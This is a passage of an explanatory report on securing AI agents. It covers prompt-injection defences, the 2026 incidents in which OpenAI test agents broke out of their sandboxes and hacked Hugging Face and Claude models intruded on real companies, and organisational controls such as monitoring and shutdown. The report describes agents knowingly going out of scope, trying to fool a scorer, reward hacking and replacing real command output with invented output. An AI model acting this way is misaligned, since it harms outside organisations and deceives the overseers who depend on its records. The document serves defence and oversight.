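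CaMeL also records where each piece of data came from and who may receive it. Even if the wrong product name led the search to the salary spreadsheet, a rule against sending personnel files outside the company would block the last step. Ordinary software enforces that rule, so it works whether or not a model recognises the attack.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office-style jobs for agents, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for a system without the defence. It has most trouble when the right steps depend on what the untrusted text says. If the employee writes, "Do whatever Ms Okafor asks in her email," the first model can't plan without reading the email. Someone also has to write the rules about who may receive what, and the protection depends on how good those rules are. If the user only wants a summary of an email, CaMeL can't stop the email's text from making that summary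 false.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a simpler test that a company can apply before it builds anything. In any one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- [A] It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change something or communicate externally.

The rule adapts Willison's three conditions but broadens the third to include changes such as deleting a file or marking an email as read, so it covers sabotage as well as theft. If a job needs all three properties, Meta says that the agent must not work alone and that a person or some other reliable check must approve its actions.

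An agent's combination of permissions may change during a session, with care. For example, the wholesale company's assistant could research a new client on the web without access to company files, then permanently lose its outside connection before gaining access to the files. The text it read online may still contain an attack, but the agent can no longer send anything out. Starting a fresh session is another option, but it doesn't help if something carries over from the old one, such as a poisoned note in the assistant's memory.

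Meta accepts that some useful jobs don't fit the rule, such as background work with nobody available to approve it. An agent limited to two of the properties can still do harm. It could send fraudulent messages to strangers without having any private data, and a user may approve a warning without reading it. Meta therefore treats the rule as an addition to least privilege, under which an agent gets only the access its task requires. For example, the wholesale company's assistant can complete just as many tasks without access to salaries.

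## Agents that exceed their authority without an attacker

Limiting an agent's access also protects against harm that occurs without an attacker. To make progress on its task, an agent may break into a system its user never mentioned. This usually takes a goal, an obstacle on the ordinary route to it, more access than the task requires, and enough persistence to keep trying other routes.

OpenAI gives a small example in its technical report on the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. An agent in training had to get a post on a test social media site to show a particular time, but the site had no setting for this. The agent searched its environment, found that its browser had administrator powers, and used them to take control of the machine and change the time. This stage of training was reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards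 successful attempts so that the model becomes more likely to repeat them. The agent got its reward, so the training also reinforced the break-in.

Nobody had asked for that break-in. A filter can try to detect instructions that an outsider plants through prompt injection, and a provider can close the account of a user who deliberately misuses an agent. Neither defence would have helped here, because the request was harmless and the agent had read nothing malicious.

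### How the Hugging Face intrusion began

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two models could write exploits. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The benchmark, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known vulnerability, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a hidden flag. OpenAI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards to measure their full ability.

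Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible because the vulnerability offered no way to reach the flag. The benchmark's creators estimate that this affects 30 to 40% of the target programs, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident.

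The agents ran in separate sandboxes with no direct internet access, but they could install software from a shared internal server. They found they could leave messages for each other on this server. It also had flaws, unknown to its maker, that gave the agents a way to reach the internet.

From 7 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough budget to run for days. On the evening of 8 July, one agent stuck on an impossible task posted a request for help on the server. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and begun to divide up the work. One agent with a large budget sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments while it was active.

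Within hours the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could produce the right answer to any task without exploiting anything. But many had read the benchmark's paper and concluded that a scorer would check how they had obtained the flag, so the agents began a large effort to find out how the scorer worked and how to fool it. OpenAI's version had no such check, and submitting the generated flags would have worked.

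### From the test to Hugging Face's servers

That effort led them to Hugging Face, which they thought might hold information about the scorer or records of earlier tests. On 10 July an agent found 14 users' Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shared them with the others. The next morning it uploaded a dataset that made a Hugging Face server disclose some of its own secrets. That afternoon another agent ran commands on the company's servers.

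About 700 agents took part in the attack. Of the 533 that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack started, more than 90% joined in.

The agents had administrator access to several groups of servers less than 13 hours after first running code at Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and took credentials for the company's private network and internal messaging. They also copied some private data and altered a private repository, though the change never reached live software. Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

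Many of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and METR does not know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

### What the agents' reasoning shows

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning. OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online, but METR thinks they were mainly trying to get information about the scorer, since many had already concluded that their tasks had no solution.

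METR had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The model labelled 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or other agents' records, and 21 in helping other agents. The scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and solutions or records for about 30%. METR did not check these classifications carefully and says the two motives were often hard to tell apart. If METR is right, the attack was part of an attempt to deceive the scorer, which is more worrying than copying an answer.

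The agents' reasoning, which METR later read, contradicts Fortune's July report that the models did not know they were hacking (Fortune, 2026). One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

A few agents held back. One refused to join because the activity looked malicious. Another objected that a plan to email a dataset's owner would be social engineering (tricking a person into giving access), and the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

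Messages from other agents had some of the same effects as prompt injection, although no outsider wrote them. Agents accepted assignments from agents they had no reason to trust, and some ruined their own chances on a task to run an experiment for the group. OpenAI trains its models to cooperate through an official tool, and thinks they carried this behaviour over to the improvised message board.

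Some agents also tried to falsify the records of what they had done. In at least 96 of the records METR reviewed, an agent had replaced a command's real output with invented output. METR found only small, obvious tests of this technique, and the agents' reasoning was about fooling the automated scorer, not people. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's report, which says that none of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. An investigator who relies on an agent's own record would need to know which account is correct.

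### Missed warnings

OpenAI had several opportunities to stop the agents earlier. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 4 July, the agents' activity took the shared server offline, and responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it.

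OpenAI rebuilt the server, fixed the flaw that had given the agents control, and resumed cyber tests on 7 July. The next day, agents got back onto the internet by another route. OpenAI says its incident-response leaders did not understand the significance of the messages at the time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

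Hugging Face discovered the attack on its own. It disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and said it had notified law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's own data.

On 19 July an alert finally led OpenAI to its own agents, which by then were attacking its research systems. Some of them had taken over the machine they were running on by using a publicly known Linux flaw that OpenAI had not yet patched there. On 20 July OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, which connected the two companies' investigations, and OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

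METR's investigation was independent but narrow. OpenAI set the dates it covered and could redact non-public information, though METR says, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, some of which ran to millions of tokens. That model had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the model's analysis was misleading. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or whether OpenAI's fixes will work.

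### Incidents involving Claude

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs, or about one in 23,500, Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. A few days later AISI reported a separate case from its own testing, which Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes.

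| Incident | Cause | Harm | Time to disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Faulty isolation: agents broke out through unknown flaws | Administrator access, stolen credentials, private code and data | 3 days after the attack ended (Hugging Face), 8 days (OpenAI) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 attacks a real company with the same name as a fictional target | Misconfiguration: the test had internet access by mistake | Stolen credentials and access to several hundred rows of production data | 6 days after Anthropic found it |
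| Claude Mythos 5 publishes a malicious software package | Same misconfiguration | The package ran on 15 real systems, and Claude used stolen credentials to enter a security company's systems | 6 days after Anthropic found it |
| An Anthropic research model scans about 9,000 targets and breaks into one | Same misconfiguration | One company's web application compromised | 6 days after Anthropic found it |
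| Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's test | Excess permissions: AISI had deliberately given it internet access | Unauthorised actions on the live internet | Reported on 4 August |

Anthropic disclosed its three incidents soon after finding them, but the earliest dated from April. The two organisations it could reach before publishing had not noticed the break-ins.

In Anthropic's tests, the models were told they had no internet access, so they could reasonably assume at first that any computer they found was part of the exercise. They did have access, because Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment, had misunderstood each other. The models used basic methods, such as guessing weak passwords, and did not have to break out of anything.

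The three models behaved differently when they found signs that the targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised this in all four runs and carried on. Mythos 5 noted that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks gave the year as 2026. The research model, the newest of the three, stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

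Anthropic sees this as a possible sign that more advanced models behave better, but cautions that the three cases were not a controlled comparison. Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in AISI's test, and a mistaken belief that it had no internet access could not explain those actions.

### Rates in controlled tests

AISI has also counted agents' unsanctioned actions on the internet, recording 19 in 10 of 122 test runs. About 8% of runs therefore included at least one, though with so few runs the true rate could be roughly 4% to 15%.

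In September 2026 AISI reported on a pre-release test of GPT-6 Astra, run in a simulation with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they trust, as the Mythos 5 package did. Nobody had asked for the attack, and its targets were outside the scope of the task. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs.

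This weakens the hope that newer models will behave better, but it doesn't prove that Astra was more inclined to exceed its authority. AISI counted completed attacks, and a more capable model completes more of the attacks it starts.

These rates don't apply to ordinary use. The models lacked their usual safeguards and had been told to attack something, so crossing a boundary differed little from what they were already doing. Long, difficult tests also make crossing a boundary more likely. OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the message board. An agent that updates a customer database has a different task and usually a much smaller budget.

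After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI tested how often a model would break into outside systems during ExploitGym. The rate fell more than 100-fold when OpenAI used the standard instructions and supporting software from its commercial products. OpenAI also found that a second model, which reviews risky actions in those products, would have flagged most of the dangerous steps. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary, and it was testing its own safeguards.

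Even a low rate can matter when people use agents at scale. If one long task in 10,000 led to a break-in and a provider's customers ran 100,000 such tasks a day, there would be ten break-ins a day. Agents in ordinary use also hold real passwords, which test agents should not have.

### Containment or alignment?

Many of the failures would be familiar to any security team. OpenAI gave many agents the same login, left a known flaw unpatched and did not follow up on alerts. Hugging Face credentials were publicly exposed. OpenAI concludes that least privilege, network separation and strong authentication remain as vital as ever. Anthropic first described its own incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs the model and connects it to tools).

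Poor containment doesn't explain why the agents tried to get out. There is good evidence that alignment, the extent to which a model's behaviour matches what its developers and users intend, also failed. The agents recognised that they were going out of bounds and continued. OpenAI found that this sort of probing had increased during a training run that contributed to the research model, because some of it had earned rewards. In another task from that period, an agent that had to recreate a hidden program earned its reward by stealing a copy. Earning a reward without doing the task as intended is called reward hacking.

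AISI's case is hard to explain as a containment failure, because AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic has since moved closer to the alignment explanation, saying in a later assessment that its pre-release checks did not warn that "misalignment of this severity was present".

Misalignment of this kind doesn't require a hostile model or a secret long-term plan. One of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the incident "a major warning shot". A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, which republished the post, suggests a simpler explanation, that a system trying very hard to complete a task may hide information or influence its evaluator because doing so helps it succeed. The evidence fits this explanation well, but the explanation is not very reassuring, since companies want agents that try hard.

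A simple calculation shows why both kinds of failure matter. Suppose a barrier stops 999 out of every 1,000 attempts. If 1,200 agents each try once, there is a 70% chance that at least one gets through. If better training reduced the number of agents that try to 12, the chance would fall to about 1%. A barrier that let through only one attempt in 100,000 could achieve the same reduction. Real agents also share what they learn, so the danger grows faster than this calculation suggests.

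Containment is more urgent for tests because a developer can isolate a test network now, whereas nobody yet knows how to train this behaviour out reliably. Alignment matters more for agents in everyday use because they need access to real systems to be useful. According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigations to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the planned fixes address the cause. This would make it much clearer how far training can solve the problem.

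### Pauses and repairs

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and five days later stopped all training and use of the research model and its derivatives. Forlini (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, that the company also paused some other training for two weeks and introduced new security rules. OpenAI applied the stricter controls it set for Astra to all its other cyber work, and kept a significant number of training and test runs on hold until it could move them to more secure systems.

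OpenAI now requires high-risk code from its models to run in virtual machines with two independent layers of network controls. It is also adding decoys to its research systems and building tools to shut down a whole class of tests at once. In training, it is making more use of rewards that discourage unsafe behaviour and setting thresholds for when staff must intervene.

The company has also extended automated monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions to more of its training and testing. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and they are supposed to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. That is plausible, but staff had already received an alert on 27 June and let the test continue, so the rule about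 pausing may matter more than the earlier warning.

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began its review. It later resumed internal tests, but by the end of August it had not said when external tests of unreleased models would restart, according to Gizmodo. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, becoming the second major developer to reveal such a pause (Nolan, 2026). Most of this training had resumed by the end of August, but some of the riskiest training environments still needed manual review or better monitoring, according to OODA Loop.

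Anthropic said the pauses gave it time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Gizmodo reports that this effort began in early April, before Anthropic discovered the incidents in July, so it was not a response to them.

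Anthropic has since added a test that recreates the conditions behind the incidents, using a deliberately misconfigured hacking challenge with no legitimate solution. But the company warns that it still struggles to identify the most worrying behaviour before release, and that monitoring models and reducing reward hacking both become harder as models advance.

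## Permissions, monitoring and governance inside organisations

Companies that use agents have to decide what each one may open, change and spend. Suppose a wholesale company wants an agent to read suppliers' quotes, compare prices, place orders and prepare payments. The agent might do this for years, while the company's staff, its suppliers and the underlying model change.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) describes how an agent can go wrong. An organisation gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts to avoid delays, and checks these permissions only at launch. Other agents come to trust whatever it produces. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, gains the agent's access, and can change contracts and approve payments. The logs show normal activity by a trusted agent, so no alert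 goes off.

### Approval, inventory and ownership

CISA (2026) announced this guidance on 1 May on behalf of six cybersecurity agencies in five countries. The agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information. Taken literally, that rules out an agent that pays suppliers. The wholesale company could still let the assistant compare quotes and draft orders, and leave payments to its staff. But the agencies also recommend human approval for high-impact actions, so they evidently expect some organisations to give agents riskier tasks.

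One suggestion is to increase an agent's independence in stages. A purchasing assistant, for example, could spend its first month only making recommendations, then start placing small orders with existing suppliers. If it makes too many mistakes, the company can move it back a stage.

After approving the assistant, the company adds it to an inventory that lists its purpose, model, tools, data and owner. This keeps the company from forgetting about an agent that still has working passwords. The agencies recommend regularly comparing the inventory with the agents that are running, and refusing access to any that aren't listed. But an inventory doesn't stop an employee from pasting a confidential price list into a chatbot on a personal phone. The NCSC's 2026 annual review warns about such "shadow AI", according to techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them*.

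The assistant's owner has to explain any strange order and decide each year whether the company still needs the assistant. Without a named owner, everyone may assume that somebody else is checking. If the owner leaves, the company has to name a new one. Even a diligent owner may be unable to explain a mistake when several agents plan, check and pay for an order, because it can be hard to establish which agent went wrong.

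### Identity and credentials

Some companies let an agent use an employee's account, or give many agents the same login, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face intrusion. Investigators then can't tell from the logs which person or agent placed an order, for example. If a purchasing assistant has its own identity, they can separate its actions from its owner's, and the company can lock it out without locking out anyone else.

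*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), which NIST published in October 2026, sets out ten principles for agent identity. Under these principles, a company can trace each agent back to whoever launched it (Biometric Update, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*), and the agent's access is minimal, temporary and easy to withdraw. NIST accepts that current standards and technology don't yet fully meet all ten.

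A separate identity doesn't help if a supplier's email hijacks the assistant, because the assistant will place the false order under its own name. This is the confused deputy problem again, and NIST thinks stopping it takes several measures together. One is to keep the rules about what an agent may do separate from the model that generates its attempted actions, so that ordinary software makes the final decision on access.

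Short-lived credentials limit the damage from theft. If an AI assistant's password changes every 90 days, a thief who copies it at a random moment can use it for 45 days on average. If the assistant uses a token that expires after 15 minutes, the average falls to about seven and a half minutes. That may still be long enough for a program to place hundreds of orders. Short expiry also doesn't stop a thief who controls the assistant, because that thief will receive every new token.

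Permissions can also become outdated. The six agencies describe a customer-support agent whose access the organisation checked only when the agent started up. An attacker who compromised its scheduling tool could keep using the old approvals to reach customers' accounts, and then move on to the agents that handled billing and refunds. The agencies therefore recommend checking an agent's permissions at every request.

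### Least privilege and network limits

Under least privilege, the purchasing assistant could read stock levels and quotes and create draft orders. It could not read salaries, add a supplier or change a supplier's bank details. The last two limits matter most, because an agent that can both add a supplier and pay it can send money to a fraudster with no one else involved. Companies have long divided these tasks between employees for the same reason. The agencies recommend similar divisions between agents, and say that no agent should be able to change its own privileges.

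One example of the danger of broad permissions is an agent that installs software updates and has write access to almost everything. Someone outside the IT team asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both. If it had no write access to the logs, it couldn't change them, however the request was worded.

Least privilege doesn't prevent mistakes within the agent's permissions, such as ordering 10,000 crates instead of 1,000. A spending limit helps, but a limit of £5,000 per order would still allow 20 orders of £4,900, or £98,000 in total. The company therefore needs a daily limit as well.

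The company can also restrict the assistant's network access to an allowlist of approved destinations, such as its suppliers' ordering sites. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) recommends this for agents in training and testing, with all their traffic passing through a monitored gateway. An allowlist stops a hijacked assistant from sending files to an unknown server, but the assistant could still put confidential information in the notes on an order to an approved supplier.

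Meserole divides an agent's security into four layers: the model, the harness around it, the environment it runs in and the tools it can use. The model and harness can fail in ways that are hard to predict, whereas fixed rules can control the environment and the tools. For most companies this is a good reason to start with permissions and network limits, because they work whatever the model does. These controls still need careful configuration, and NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to expect agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in it.

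### Human approval

Some actions are hard to undo, such as making a payment, deleting records or accepting a contract. The agencies recommend that a person approve high-impact actions like these before an agent carries them out. They add that the system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval. If agents made that decision themselves, a hijacked or overeager agent could skip approval.

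For moderate risks, the agencies suggest requiring several agents to agree. This offers less protection if the agents run on the same model, because one misleading invoice may cause the same error in all of them.

Human approval can also fail through fatigue. If the owner approves 60 payments a day and one in 6,000 is fraudulent, the owner will see a fraudulent payment about once every 100 working days, and by then may be approving everything without reading it.

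To measure how often the owner approves payments that should be rejected, the company can add test payments of this kind and automatically cancel any the owner approves. If the owner approves 8 of 20, the best estimate is that the owner wrongly approves 40% of such payments, though with only 20 tests the true figure could be from about 20% to 64%.

The company can also require fewer approvals. Ordinary accounting software can pass any payment that matches both an order and a delivery and goes to a bank account the company has used before. If only five of the 60 payments then need approval, the owner can spend 12 times as long on each. The approval screen should show facts from the payment system, such as a change of bank account. If it shows only the assistant's explanation, a hijacked assistant can supply a convincing but false one.

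### What monitoring records

A useful record of the assistant's work includes the prompts it received, the material it read, each tool call and its result, which information went where, and any changes to the assistant's permissions. These records are most useful when read together. For example, a log might show that the assistant opened an invoice at 14:02 and tried to change the supplier's bank details at 14:03. The permission system would refuse the change, but the sequence suggests that the invoice contained a prompt injection.

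The agencies recommend that agents have no write access to logs, and that a person review any request to delete logs. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion article by the chief operating officer of the security vendor Mitiga, recommends treating an agent's account of its own actions only as a claim. The system that received the agent's request keeps a separate log, which is better evidence. This advice seems sound after the Hugging Face intrusion, in which some agents replaced the real output of commands with invented output.

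Monitoring software uses fixed rules to flag some actions, such as any attempt to change bank details or more than 50 orders in an hour. Rules are cheap and easy to explain, but they miss anything the people who wrote them didn't anticipate. An AI reviewer, a second model that compares the assistant's actions with its task, can flag an order for garden furniture when the task was to buy printer paper. But the reviewer also makes mistakes, and an injection in the material it reads may mislead it too.

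Decoys work on agents as well as intruders. NIST, NSA and CISA suggest placing decoys where an agent should never go, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The agencies also recommend having both people and AI systems attack the monitors to find weaknesses.

Someone then has to act on the alerts. The security analyst on duty should be able to suspend the assistant immediately, without first finding its owner. The owner can later say whether the order made business sense. A company also needs a rule for doubtful cases. For example, OpenAI adopted a rule after the Hugging Face breach that staff pause any activity they can't show to be harmless within 30 minutes.

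### A million actions and ten harmful ones

Harmful actions are rare, so even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alerts. Suppose a large company's agents take a million actions a day and ten of them are harmful. Its monitor catches 95% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. On average, it will correctly flag 9.5 actions a day and wrongly flag about 1,000, so fewer than 1% of its alerts will be real. In general:

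share of alerts that are real = (h × c) / (h × c + (n − h) × f)

Here n is the number of actions, h is the number of harmful ones, c is the share of harmful actions the monitor catches, and f is the share of harmless actions it flags. Raising c to 100% would add only half a real alert a day. For half of all alerts to be real, f would have to fall from 0.1% to about 0.001%.

If each alert takes five minutes to check, the company needs more than ten analysts a day. It can reduce the work in several ways:

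- Blocking by rule: suppose 300 of the false alerts and four of the harmful actions involve websites that no agent needs. If the company blocks these connections, nobody has to judge them.
- Risk tiers: suppose nine in ten actions only read harmless material, such as product catalogues, and false alerts are spread evenly across all actions. Five of the six remaining harmful actions are in the riskier tenth. Analysts could check only the alerts from that tenth.
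- Sampling: analysts could also check a random 5% of the alerts from the low-risk tier.

| Arrangement | Alerts to check per day | Analysts' hours | Harmful actions blocked or checked, out of ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monitor alone | 1,010 | 84 | 9.5 |
| With blocking rules | 706 | 59 | 9.7 |
| With blocking rules and risk tiers | 75 | 6 | 8.8 |
| With blocking rules, risk tiers and sampling | 106 | 9 | 8.8 |

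With all three measures, the work falls by nearly 90%, while the number of harmful actions that nobody blocks or checks rises from 0.5 to 1.2 a day. Sampling helps the company find harmful actions that its tiers miss, although it seems to add almost nothing in the table. If one harmful action of the same kind occurs in the low-risk tier every day, there is a 77% chance that the sample will include at least one within 30 days.

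These figures are invented, and the result depends on putting actions in the right tier. An attacker who learns which actions get little attention will try to use them. An alert may also come too late, since an analyst who reads it after 40 minutes can't reverse a payment. The riskiest actions should therefore wait for a decision instead of going ahead with an alert.

### The privacy of staff

Monitoring an agent also means monitoring the people who use it. An employee might tell the agent that an order is late because of a medical appointment, and the log would then contain health information. A complete log is also attractive to thieves because it collects material from every system the agent can read.

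Data protection law in Britain and the EU requires employers to have a lawful basis for collecting such records, to tell staff about them and to keep no more than they need. But keeping records for longer helps investigators. Mitiga's chief operating officer writes that one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July and that nobody detected it for 72 days. OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach, and Google took about four months to confirm one that its Gemini model had caused in May. A company that deleted its logs after 30 days would have had no record of any of these incidents left to investigate.

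As a compromise, the company could keep the two kinds of record for different lengths of time. It could store records of which files the assistant opened, and when, for a year, and delete the text of conversations after a month unless an alert concerns them. Analysts could read the conversations only when investigating an alert, and the company could log each time they did. These rules would also make it harder for managers to use security records to check how hard people work.

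### Shutdown, incident plans and retirement

To shut down the purchasing assistant, the company has to stop the model, any other agents working for it, and any scheduled tasks or pending orders. It also has to withdraw the assistant's credentials, preferably through an identity system that the assistant can't affect. Shutting the assistant down doesn't reverse payments it has already made.

NIST, NSA and CISA recommend policies for shutting down an agent when it behaves in unintended ways, when monitoring fails, or when someone tampers with the monitoring. People will hesitate to shut down an assistant that orders stock if the warehouse would then run out, so shutdown is easier when staff can still buy stock by hand.

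A rehearsal can show whether the plan works. It might start with a supplier ringing to ask about a large order that nobody at the company remembers placing. Staff would then have to identify the agent responsible, suspend it, list its recent orders and tell the suppliers concerned. NIST, NSA and CISA also recommend giving outsiders a way to report such incidents. This is useful because the victim may notice before the agent's operator does, as Hugging Face did.

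The three agencies define a "control incident" as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. They exclude actions caused by prompt injection, which they treat as instructed by the attacker. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the test is whether the agent itself departed from its mandate. The distinction helps identify the cause, but on the day of the strange order the wholesale company won't know whether a supplier's email contained hidden instructions. Its plan should therefore start with what happened and classify the event later.

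Before restarting the assistant, the company should check that its monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown controls work. It also needs to know which model version and instructions were in use at the time, because an investigator may otherwise be unable to reproduce the behaviour.

When the company retires the assistant, it withdraws every credential, including any that suppliers issued for their own ordering sites. It disconnects the tools, deletes the assistant's stored memory, updates the inventory and keeps the logs for as long as its policy requires. Someone should then try the old credentials to confirm that they no longer work, because a forgotten key on one supplier's site would let anyone who found it place orders in the company's name.

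### What the frameworks ask for

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software security problems, has a *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026*. It covers hijacked goals, misused tools, abused identities and privileges, compromised suppliers, unexpected code execution, poisoned memory, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, misplaced human trust and rogue agents. The wholesale company could use this as a checklist when designing the purchasing assistant. For poisoned memory, for example, the company should ask who could plant a false note about a supplier's bank details.

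MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of the methods attackers use against AI systems. ATLAS is more useful for testing the assistant's defences and describing an attack after it happens. The six agencies recommend OWASP's work and ATLAS for threat modelling. But they warn that ATLAS and OWASP's separate list for language models concentrate on weaknesses in the models and may miss some attacks specific to agents.

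NIST's work is broader but unfinished. In December 2025 it published a preliminary draft of a profile on AI and cybersecurity, covering how to secure AI systems, use AI for defence and thwart attacks that use AI. Covington's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that the draft follows the six functions of NIST's general cybersecurity framework: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. The draft suggests priorities and further reading but gives no specific instructions. NIST planned to publish a fuller draft in 2026, but its project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still gives the status as "Reviewing Comments".

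More detailed instructions should come from a separate NIST project, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, which adapts an existing catalogue of security controls to AI. NIST plans one set for single agents and another for groups of agents, but so far it has released only an outline for predictive AI, which makes forecasts or classifications. NIST's identity principles and the October practices on incidents are more directly relevant to agents, though the October practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents.

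That last limit is the main complaint in the Mitiga article. The organisations that the developers' agents broke into were not training or testing agents, so the practices are not aimed at them. The article also criticises the practices for leaving identity out of the layers that organisations should monitor. This criticism is fair for a company like the wholesaler, because most of what its assistant does will show up as logins and requests to other systems.

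The NCSC's December 2026 advice, which followed AISI's Zero Energy test, is mostly about keeping attackers out. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, tells organisations to take systems off the internet if they don't need to be there, to patch vulnerabilities within hours instead of days, and to replace or disconnect internet-facing systems that they can't scan, patch or monitor. He considers any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date, Help Net Security reports. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Haigh acknowledges that the measures aren't new but says organisations now need them more urgently.

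Earlier NCSC advice deals more directly with a company's own agents. In August the agency called for sandboxing, human oversight and tight access controls for autonomous agents (Mascellino (2026), in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*). Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, also asked for "real-time oversight" after the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic (UKTN (2026), in *NCSC concerned over ‘unsanctioned actions’ of frontier AI models*).

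In November the NCSC published an eight-point plan against automated attack tools such as ARTEX, which began as software for legitimate security testing. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that these tools mostly look for easy targets, such as default passwords and misconfigured systems. The plan includes limits on how many requests an account can make and decoys that waste an attacking agent's time. The wholesale company would need both kinds of advice, because governing its assistant well does little to stop an attacker who can log in to the payment system directly.

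### From advice to duties

All this guidance is voluntary, and most of the firmer commitments apply to the developers of models. The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. The law presumes that a model is in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The cybersecurity requirement should make a model's weights harder to steal, but it doesn't cover what the wholesale company's assistant may access.

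Other parts of the Act, once they apply, will require organisations that use "high-risk" AI systems to arrange human oversight and keep logs for at least six months. The high-risk category covers uses such as hiring and credit decisions, so an ordinary purchasing assistant would probably fall outside it.

In the United States, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but the accord is voluntary. Illinois' SB 315 also provides for audits.

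An audit's value depends on its scope and the auditor's access. If an auditor checks 60 randomly chosen agents and finds no excessive permissions, as many as 5% of the company's agents could still have them. The result also applies only to the date of the audit, because an employee may give an agent wider access the following week. Audits are better at finding missing inventories and untested shutdown plans than at predicting what an agent will do.

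Reporting is also mostly voluntary where no ordinary cybersecurity incident has occurred. NIST, NSA and CISA tell organisations to meet any existing legal duty to report incidents to CISA, and ask them to share control incidents and near-misses with the government voluntarily. Customers could make such guidance more binding by writing it into contracts, which is probably the quickest way for the wholesale company to get commitments from its assistant's supplier.

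### How common the controls are

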